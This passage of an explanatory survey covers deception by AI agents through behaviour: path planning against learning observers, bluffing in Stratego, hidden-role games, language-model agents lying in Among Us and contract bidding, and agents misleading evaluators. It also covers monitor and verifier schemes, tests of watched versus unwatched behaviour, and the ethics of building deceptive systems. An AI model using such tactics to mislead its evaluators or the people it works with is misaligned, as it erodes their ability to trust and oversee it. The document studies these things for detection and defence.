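### Watchers that learn from each journey

An uninformed rival may become informed if it meets the same deceiver often enough. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* extends one-off route planning to a series of 400 journeys through a simulated grid with five possible destinations. The watcher is a neural network already trained on honest, direct routes. It sees roughly the first half of each journey and estimates how likely each destination is. Afterwards it learns the whole route and the true destination, and adjusts its estimates for next time. The deceiver also learns the watcher's estimates.

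A planner that used the same kind of ambiguous route every time did well at first, because the watcher had only seen honest travellers. Its advantage faded as the watcher learned what its routes looked like. A planner that adjusted its routes after every journey also became less effective, because it was responding to the watcher's previous estimates and the watcher had changed them by the next journey.

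The paper's own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, adds another adjustment after every two journeys. It changes the starting point for the planner's later corrections so that they work better against a watcher that is also changing. Throughout the 400 journeys, it kept the probability the watcher gave to the true destination lower than any other method, though its routes were slightly longer.

In a further test, simulated pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever destination the watcher thought most likely. Whichever method the agent used, the pirates caught it more often as the watcher gained experience, but Deceptive Meta Planning slowed the increase.

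The set-up favours the deceiver in two ways. The watcher gives the planner its estimates after each journey, which a real enemy wouldn't do, and it makes only one small update each time, based on the latest route. It is also unclear why the method works. The paper's mathematical argument is that the planner anticipates how the watcher will learn, but the program's calculation leaves out some of the terms involved. The planner's routes also became more varied over time, which alone could make them harder to learn.

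### Rivals that count

A rival that learns from a deceiver's past actions can still be misled if it learns the wrong thing. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies rivals that count how often the deceiver has taken each action but ignore the order. One common rule for such a rival is to choose whatever would have worked best against the record so far. The paper compares this rival to a pool shark's victim, who judges the shark by games the shark deliberately played badly.

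Suppose a guard moves a single item to site A or site B each night. The thief searches whichever site has held the item more often, and chooses A if the counts are equal. The guard can beat the thief every night by alternating between the sites, starting with B.

| Night | Thief's count before searching | Thief searches | Guard has put the item at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0, B 0 | A | B |
| 2 | A 0, B 1 | B | A |
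| 3 | A 1, B 1 | A | B |
| 4 | A 1, B 2 | B | A |

The thief's counts are accurate, and they are equal after any even number of nights. A thief that tracked the order would spot the pattern within days and find the item every night.

Ahmadi and colleagues measure the value of such tricks with a "deception bonus", the difference between what the deceiver gains from the best possible sequence of actions and what it could gain by announcing fixed odds for its actions and sticking to them. In the example, the best odds the guard could announce are 50:50, which would lose the item half the time, so the bonus is half an item per night. By this definition, a random patrol with known odds is not deceptive, even though it is unpredictable.

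The bonus can be arbitrarily large in some games and zero in others, such as those where the rival has one action that is best whatever the deceiver does. In randomly generated games, the average bonus was much larger when the players' interests were directly opposed than when they could overlap. It also grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The rival in these games never realises it is being deceived, however many rounds are played.

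Finding the best sequence can be very difficult for the deceiver. Over 100 rounds, a program has to consider about 5,000 combinations of action counts if there are two actions, and about 47 trillion if there are ten. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best result is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every game.

The deceiver also needs to know how its rival learns. If it knows only that the rival uses one of several counting rules, it can try out a plan for each and gradually favour the plan that works best. The paper guarantees that this approach achieves about half the best possible payoff in the long run, provided the rival has a limited memory and the deceiver has a neutral action it can repeat until the rival has forgotten everything else.

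### What suspicion costs the rival

Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research on learning rules that allow no deception bonus, so a rival can protect itself by choosing how it learns. In the two-site game, the thief can ignore the guard and toss a coin. The table shows how often the thief finds the goods under three rules.

| Thief's rule | Honest guard | Guard that always visits the empty site | Guard that tosses a coin |
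|---|---|---|---|
| Search the visited site | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Search the other site | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ignore the guard and toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A thief that ignores the guard cannot be misled, but it succeeds half as often against an honest guard. Doing the opposite of what the evidence suggests is even riskier. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao must choose between an easy main road and the dreadful Huarong Road. He sees campfires along the Huarong Road, assumes they are a bluff and goes that way, where his enemy Kongming, who lit the fires, is waiting.

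How suspicious a thief should be depends on how many guards are honest and how many sites there are. Suppose a share h of guards always visit the full site and the rest always visit an empty one. The visited site is then full with probability h, and each of the others is full with probability (1 − h)/(n − 1), where n is the number of sites. The thief should search the visited site whenever h is greater than 1/n. With six sites and only 30% of guards honest, the visited site has a 30% chance of being full, and each other site has a 14% chance. A thief that expects to be misled should therefore still follow the guard, even though the 70% of guards who are dishonest will fool it every time.

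A thief that deals with the same guard repeatedly can learn whether to trust it. How quickly it learns depends on how often honest guards stop at empty sites for innocent reasons, such as a blocked path. A thief that starts out 90% sure that the guard is honest will become less sure each time it finds nothing at a site the guard visits.

| Empty sites found in a row | Confidence if honest guards stop at empty sites 5% of the time | Confidence if they do so 50% of the time |
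|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 31% | 82% |
| 2 | 2% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 4 | Almost 0% | 36% |

When honest guards are erratic, a dishonest guard can go undetected for longer. If the thief gave up on any guard after two empty sites in a row, it would wrongly reject a quarter of the erratic honest guards. If it waited for four, it would wrongly reject only 6% of them but waste four searches on every dishonest guard.

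Deceivers that hide in natural variation may leave a pattern in it. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models a predator that approaches its prey under cover of the forest's ordinary noises. Without a predator, each noise is independent of the last. The predator adds noise as it comes closer, and the prey uses the sequence to decide whether to stay vigilant. In equilibrium, deception makes streaks more likely to continue the longer they last. The prey can look for such streaks, but even a safe forest will sometimes produce a long one by chance.

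A thief could also watch the guard from a hiding place to see whether it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is there. Shim and Arkin's guard would fail this test, because it goes back to its full sites as soon as its camera loses the thief. An honest guard might also fail if it responds to a thief by rushing to check a vulnerable entrance. A thief that treats every change in routine as a trick will then ignore a guard that is showing it where to go.

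## What this implies for deception among AI agents

Shim and Arkin wrote the rule for the false patrol by hand. Their robots show that misdirection can delay a thief, but not that a machine would pick up the trick by itself. The worry about AI agents is that they might, and it rests on four premises:

1. Agents work out one another's goals and secrets from behaviour.
2. Training rewards agents for results, whatever behaviour produced them.
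3. Where agents' interests conflict, training can therefore produce misleading behaviour that nobody programmed.
4. Checks that read only the agents' messages will miss it.

### Agents learn from what others do

The watchers in path-planning research infer goals using a formula that researchers gave them, but other programs have learned to read behaviour. In the board game Stratego, each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces. The opponent sees where a piece moves but learns its rank only when it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program with a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from everything visible so far. Before each move, the program draws likely arrangements from this network, plays out its options against each one and favours the moves that do best on average. It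 beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

A program that interprets an opponent's behaviour can get it wrong. Ataraxos's network learned from games the program played against itself, so it interprets an opponent's moves as if the opponent played like Ataraxos. An opponent could in principle exploit this by moving a weak piece the way Ataraxos moves a strong one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for such weaknesses in a program he knew would not adapt to him, and he won once.

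Agents most plausibly need to read each other's behaviour when they are rivals or strangers, who have little reason to trust each other's messages. Two warehouse robots from the same maker can send each other their destinations instead.

### Training rewards results

Ataraxos learned by becoming more likely to make decisions that had led to wins. This kind of training rewards winning by bluff as much as winning by force.

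For language-model agents, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, describe the problem as a gap between how well an agent does and how well it appears to do:

evaluation error = observed return − true return

Suppose an evaluator who checks only the final answer gives an honest agent's work 80 points, which is its true worth. The evaluator gives another agent's work 90 points, though it is worth only 60. Training on these scores will favour the second agent, because its evaluation error of 30 points exceeds its 20-point shortfall in true worth. Li and colleagues use a proof from earlier research that a worse agent can score higher only if its advantage in evaluation error is at least as large as its shortfall in true return.

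Developers can also score an agent's steps and penalise dishonesty directly. This weakens the premise but doesn't remove it, because the scorer has to recognise a misleading step, and a visit to an empty site looks like any other visit.

Rewarding agents for results does not always favour deception. When agents share the benefits of success, the same kind of training can make them more informative, as it did in one group of evolving robots.

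### Robots that evolved misleading lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also shine a blue light, which had no agreed meaning. A robot's genes set the strengths of the 30 connections from its sensors to its tracks and light. A robot gained a point for every moment at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison. Floreano and colleagues started with random genes and, for 500 generations, bred each new generation from the most successful robots or colonies.

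Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place. When each colony consisted of identical robots and the researchers selected whole colonies, the lights became useful. In 12 of 20 runs the robots lit up mainly near the food, and in the other eight they lit up mainly near the poison.

When the robots in a colony were unrelated and the researchers selected individuals, the robots tended to shine their lights far from the food in every run. In 17 of the 20 runs, other robots still tended to approach blue light. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

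Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots evolved to follow blue light because, at first, it happened to indicate food. Early robots shone at random, but they gathered at the food, so most of the light was there. Once robots had evolved to approach blue light, it became worthwhile to shine elsewhere, which misled other robots. The robots' attraction to blue light then declined over the last 200 generations.

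The robots in this arena emit light, which is linked to their movement because they have to stay near the food to score. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tracked how much the lights revealed about the food's location. They revealed most in generation 16. The robots then evolved to shine less near the food, and the information fell sharply over the next 30 generations. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never shone near the food at all, so most were hiding the true rather than showing the false, in the terms used for patrols.

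The information in the robots' lights never fell to zero, and 11.2% of the robots still shone more than half of the time they were near the food. As the lights became less informative, other robots paid less attention to them, so a robot lost less by shining near the food. Learned concealment may therefore limit itself, since an agent gains little by hiding a cue that its rivals have stopped using. But the robots' controllers were very simple, and more capable agents could find another cue to exploit.

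### Agents that act on others' beliefs

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser built a game in which six soldiers can only move and shoot. Four blue soldiers have to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find and kill the general, and one green soldier scores points by cutting down trees. The blue soldiers can't see anyone else's team, so they have to judge who is on which team by behaviour.

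The researchers gave the red soldier a bonus for actions that made its role harder to guess. The bonus is −log ρ, where:

ρ = probability that a red soldier would act this way ÷ probability that a soldier of unknown role would

Suppose a blue soldier thinks that a stranger is red with probability 20%, green with 20% and blue with 60%. With invented figures for how often each kind of soldier acts in a certain way, the bonus works like this:

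| Action | Red does it | Green does it | Blue does it | ρ | Blue's belief in "red" afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 30% | 5% | 10% | 2.3 | 46% | −0.84 |
| Walks to the trees | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0.5 | 10% | +0.69 |

The red soldier has to estimate all of this from its own point of view, including what the blue soldier can see.

Blue soldiers gave the other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when they trained against red soldiers with the bonus and 0.707 when they trained against red soldiers without it. The margins of error are 0.08 and 0.07, so chance could explain the difference. It is also unclear whether watching the deceptive soldiers was worse than not watching. Aitchison and colleagues say that a blue soldier guessing from team sizes alone would score 0.659, which is higher than 0.617 but within its margin of error. Their benchmark is hard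 to reproduce, and in a full game, a blue soldier that knows its own role and guesses the other five from the team sizes would score about 0.45 on the same kind of average.

The bonus raised the red soldier's average score from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale from −10 to 10, so it still usually lost.

These results are also the best evidence that conflict alone does not produce deception. Without the bonus, green soldiers learned to deceive despite having little stake in the conflict, while red soldiers did not, although they had an obvious reason to. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red soldiers were pretending to be green, which made blue soldiers hostile to green ones, so green soldiers had to stop looking green. Deception may be too hard for an agent to discover even when it would help, and an agent may also learn it for reasons its designers did not foresee.

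Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, removed the built-in preference for deception. Their agent estimates what observers believe about its role, and a separate network learns the value of each set of beliefs from the rewards that follow. Training then favours actions that should lead observers to valuable beliefs within the next k steps. The agent learns to reveal its role if it tends to win when others recognise it, and to hide its role if it tends to lose.

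They tested this in Aitchison and colleagues' game and in versions of Avalon, a five-player game in which two hidden spies sabotage the others' missions. The table shows how often the trained agents won, with standard errors.

| Training | Rescuing the general (red soldier) | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 10% ± 4 | 34% ± 3 |
| Added bonus for deception | 5% ± 1 | 24% ± 10 |
| Belief shaping, best version | 21% ± 14 | 56% ± 5 |

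The improvement in Avalon is large compared with the errors, but the improvement in the soldiers' game could be chance. The best version for Avalon tracked each observer's beliefs separately, so it could reveal itself to allies while staying hidden from enemies. The fixed bonus did worse than no bonus in both games, which conflicts with the small gain Aitchison and colleagues found. Sane and colleagues think an agent that tries to look innocent at every step behaves so cautiously that others notice.

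Planning further ahead can make an agent do worse, because errors in its model of the observers add up. If each step's log-probabilities are wrong by at most ε, the agent's estimate of the observers' beliefs can be wrong by up to 2kε after k steps, on a scale where 2 means completely wrong. With ε at 0.05, the limit is 0.3 after three steps and 0.5 after five. In the soldiers' game, the win rate fell from 21% when planning three steps ahead to 7% when planning five.

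The tables report wins but not what the observers came to believe. The results show that managing beliefs can help agents win, but they don't separate the gain from confusing enemies from the gain from informing allies. The agents also trained alongside their opponents, so the methods may not work against unfamiliar ones.

### Bluffing with a hidden piece

The clearest examples of misdirection that nobody programmed come from DeepNash, a Stratego program that predates Ataraxos. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained it only on games against itself, with no examples of human play and no separate model of its opponent. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on a popular website.

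In one of those games, DeepNash chased the opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if it were the 10, the strongest piece. The opponent led the Scout towards a Spy, which can capture the 10, then attacked with the Spy and lost it. In another game, the opponent apparently mistook DeepNash's real 10 for a weak piece used as a bluff, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

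Training an agent only to win can teach it to bluff. Suppose a game hides each piece's strength from the opponent, and only strong pieces chase. Opponents will learn to run from every chase, so a weak piece can chase safely too, and training will reinforce this. As weak pieces chase more often, opponents will learn to stand and fight some of the time. Play settles at the point where bluffing more often gains nothing. In self-play, the opponent learns alongside the bluffer, so bluffs sometimes work, but they don't mislead, on average, an opponent who knows how often the agent bluffs.

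Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" for convenience, to describe how a person might see the moves. This is fair, but the chase with the Scout also fits a functional definition of deception. The 8 would beat the Scout in a fight, so the chase makes sense mainly because of what the opponent might believe. The evidence is limited to a few selected moments, so it doesn't show how often the program bluffs or how much it gains by bluffing.

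Sokota and colleagues don't describe any bluffs by Ataraxos, but they say that Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, requires more bluffing and "sandbagging" (playing down one's strength) than the full game. Their Barrage program beat three of the four top-ranked players. Training the main program cost a few thousand dollars, so a small team with a fast simulator can now afford to train an agent in a setting where bluffing is useful. Ataraxos needed 163 million practice games, which would be much harder to run outside a simulator.

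### What language models do when they can talk

Most evidence on deception by language-model agents concerns what they say. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us* with four to eight players. In the game, a few hidden impostors kill the other players, who try to finish their tasks or vote the impostors out. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, a weak model by current standards.

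Another model, Gemini, labelled 91.2% of the players' deceptive remarks as equivocation, or vague talk that misleads without a definite falsehood, and 2.2% as false statements. Players equivocated more in games with more ejections, but no type of deception predicted who won.

The study classified only the impostors' words, so it does not show that deception was useless to them. The impostors also moved between rooms, killed players and escaped through vents. They won more often than the crew, and this may have been because of misleading actions, efficient killing or the crew's poor judgement. Milkowski and Weninger recorded every action and published the data, so someone could check whether impostors spent time in rooms where they had nothing to do, and whether they stayed longer when another player was present.

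In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts by making claims to a client that couldn't check them. An agent could review a session and rewrite its strategy. Where the rules allowed deception, one round of rewriting raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen model from 12% to 56%, and its false claims also increased. The researchers conclude that competition pushes agents towards deception.

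The two increases don't show that the lies won the contracts, since a rewritten strategy can improve in other ways. In longer exchanges between Qwen and another model, Kimi, the agents lied more when the rules allowed deception, but the recorded win rate was 66%, compared with 80% when the rules did not mention it. GPT-4o both played the client and identified the false claims, so the results depend on what persuades one model.

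### What they do without saying so

Li and colleagues study actions that an agent doesn't disclose. An agent might report that it has finished a task when its record of searches and tool use shows otherwise. The evaluator in their set-up sees only part of that record. They add a monitor, which reads all of it and writes a critique, and a verifier, which checks the critique. The agent then trains on this payoff:

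observed reward − λ × verifier's score

The verifier gives a score of +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly finding none and −c for a false accusation or missed deception. The penalty weight λ must be large enough to outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving. In the example with an evaluation error of 30 points, if c is 1 and the agent deceives in every run, λ must be above 30. If it deceives in half of its runs and gains the same 30 points on average, λ must be above 60. Li and colleagues prove that the scheme can still work when the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its average error on any critique stays below c/2 and the penalties remain large enough.

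In tests on three small models with four to eight billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks 26.0% more than the best alternative did. Success without deception was 15.3% higher than with the best alternative in a question-answering task and 39.8% higher in a shopping task. The advantage persisted when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent.

This is evidence of deception through action, but it differs from a false patrol in two ways. The agent misleads its evaluator rather than a rival, and it does so partly by leaving things out of a report. In a false patrol, the thief sees everything the guard does and still draws the wrong conclusion.

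There is little evidence on whether language-model agents mislead a rival when they can do so only by moving. The closest cases are the impostors in Ahn and colleagues' game and the small vision-language models that Yan and colleagues tested. Researchers could help fill this gap by putting stronger models into the soldiers' game and seeing whether the red soldier learns to act like a green one.

### Checks that read only messages

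The players in Stratego and the soldiers' game don't send messages, so there are none to check. For agents like these, the fourth premise is true almost by definition.

Language-model agents are different because they usually write something before they act. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, each player recorded its reasoning next to its chosen action. An impostor that wrote "I'll wait here so that they think I'm working" would reveal its deception to anyone who read that record, even if it said nothing to the other players. But such a note may be incomplete or wrong. Ying and colleagues found that their agents often justified or denied their own deception, so a reader would need to compare the notes with what the agents did.

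A full record of an agent's actions helps a monitor more when the agent has hidden something than when it has misled someone through visible actions. A monitor with the guard's complete route would know that the guard stopped at D for five seconds. To tell that the stop was deceptive, the monitor would also have to know that D was empty, that a thief was watching and that the guard had no other reason to be there.

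### Measuring misdirection without reading intentions

Some definitions of deception are hard to apply without looking inside an agent. The survey *AI Deception* avoids the word "intention" and covers actions as well as language. But its definition requires the rival's belief to differ from the deceiver's own, and a guard that follows a simple rule may not have a belief to compare. An investigator can learn more by changing the agent's circumstances and watching how it responds.

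One method is to compare what the agent does with and without a watcher, as Legg and colleagues did with jays. For a guard, the investigator could record the share of its visits that go to empty sites in three situations. The figures here are invented.

| Situation | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | 5% | 5% |
| A thief is watching | 60% | 60% |
| A robot that can't steal is watching | 5% | 60% |

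Both guards change their routine when a thief appears. Guard A's false visits depend on the threat of theft, while guard B's could be a reaction to any agent nearby, such as a detour to avoid a collision. Guard B might still be deceptive if it can't tell a thief from a harmless robot, as with Shim and Arkin's guard and its orange ball. The investigator would also need to hide the recording equipment, because an agent that noticed it might never behave as if it were alone.

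Comparing watched and unwatched behaviour is impossible for an agent that always has an audience, such as a Stratego program. The investigator can instead measure how much the rival loses by watching. Floreano and colleagues did this for whole colonies of robots by disabling their blue lights, and found that the unrelated robots did better without them.

Suppose one site in six is full, and a thief searches one site after seeing the guard make one stop. The loss then depends on what it is compared with.

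| What the thief sees | Thief succeeds | Change from seeing nothing | Change from seeing an honest guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | | −83 points |
| An honest guard | 100% | +83 points | |
| A false stop, and the thief is naive | 0% | −17 points | −100 points |
| A false stop, and the thief is informed | 20% | +3 points | −80 points |
| A guard that visits all six sites equally often | 17% | None | −83 points |

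If a thief does worse by watching the guard than it would have done without watching, it has been drawing false conclusions. The guard may be deceptive even if the thief does no worse, because an informed thief can protect itself. Comparing the guard with an honest one also shows when the guard is hiding information, but someone has to define honest behaviour. This is easy for a patrol and much harder for Stratego, where nobody expects honest play.

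A rival can lose without being deceived. For example, a guard can stop a thief by locking the full site. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition of intention that helps distinguish such cases from deception by referring only to behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one way of acting over another. If that outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would be content to act the other way.

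The paper's example has a defender that is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker that can't tell which. The defender's best plan is to stand its ground every time, because the attacker will attack only if it retreats. If the attacker were never going to attack, whatever it saw, the weak defender would retreat, which is the honest move. So by this definition, it had been standing its ground in order to prevent an attack.

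Suppose the defender is strong 90% of the time, and the attacker gains 10 points by attacking a weak defender and loses 10 by attacking a strong one. If weak defenders always retreated, the attacker could attack only those and gain 1 point per encounter on average. If every defender stands its ground, attacking would lose 8 points on average, so the attacker stays away and gains nothing. The bluff therefore lowers the attacker's average gain by 1 point, even though the attacker correctly estimates that 90% of the defenders standing their ground are strong.

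An investigator could do the same with a trained guard by retraining it against a thief that never steals. If the false visits disappeared, their purpose was to prevent theft. This would not prove that the guard intended the thief to believe anything, and behaviour can't easily settle that part of the dispute over intention.

Shim and Arkin's guard would fail the test for a simpler reason, which is that the definition applies to agents and the guard isn't one. The paper describes agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects, whereas the guard follows a handwritten rule that stays the same until someone rewrites it.

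### Whether to build such agents

Some uses of misdirection seem harmless or even desirable. A robot that sends a thief to an empty shed protects its owner's goods without hurting anyone, and a Stratego program that never bluffed would be a poor opponent. The techniques also have honest uses. Sane and colleagues suggest that belief shaping could help a driverless car make its intentions clear to other drivers.

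Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, argue that researchers should build deceptive systems under controlled conditions. Deception has appeared in models that nobody trained to deceive, so a ban on the research wouldn't prevent deception but would leave people less able to detect it. Starace and colleagues compare the work to research on dangerous germs, which is needed to develop vaccines.

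Their argument supports studying deceptive agents more strongly than it supports building new ones. If deception already appears by itself, researchers can examine those cases and develop tests, such as comparing watched and unwatched behaviour, without training anything to deceive. But to find out whether a test works, they need some agents that are known to be deceptive, and they can be certain about one they deliberately built to deceive.

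The most obvious danger is reuse. Starace and colleagues point out that people could also use a method for gaining false trust in a game to commit fraud or extortion, even if its inventor doesn't intend it. Software is easier to copy than a pathogen is to steal, so a laboratory's precautions matter less once someone has published the method. Deception can also be hard to undo. Starace and colleagues cite experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour that researchers had deliberately put into language models.

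They propose four levels of precaution, based on what a system could do rather than what its makers want. Researchers would rate a project on the number of ethical principles at stake, the severity of possible harm, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are. The highest rating decides the level, so a project rated 1, 1, 1, 4 and 1 would be at level 4. From level 3 upwards, researchers would also have to develop ways to detect and counter whatever they build.

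On this scale, two small robots with baskets and cones would presumably rate near the bottom. The same patrol rule on a battlefield would rate higher, because lives could depend on who was fooled by it. The ratings still involve judgement, and a research team rating its own project has a reason to choose low numbers.

The law leaves much of this to researchers. The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems whose deceptive techniques materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but exempts research and development before a product reaches the market.

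Misdirection by behaviour can also mislead people other than its target, because anyone nearby may see it. A false message can go to one recipient, but a guard's false patrol may mislead a firefighter looking for the occupied part of a warehouse as well as a thief. An owner could reduce this risk by telling friendly people and machines about the false patrol, but any of them could then reveal it to a thief. If false patrols became common, observers could no longer rely on even an honest guard's movements to learn where help was needed.
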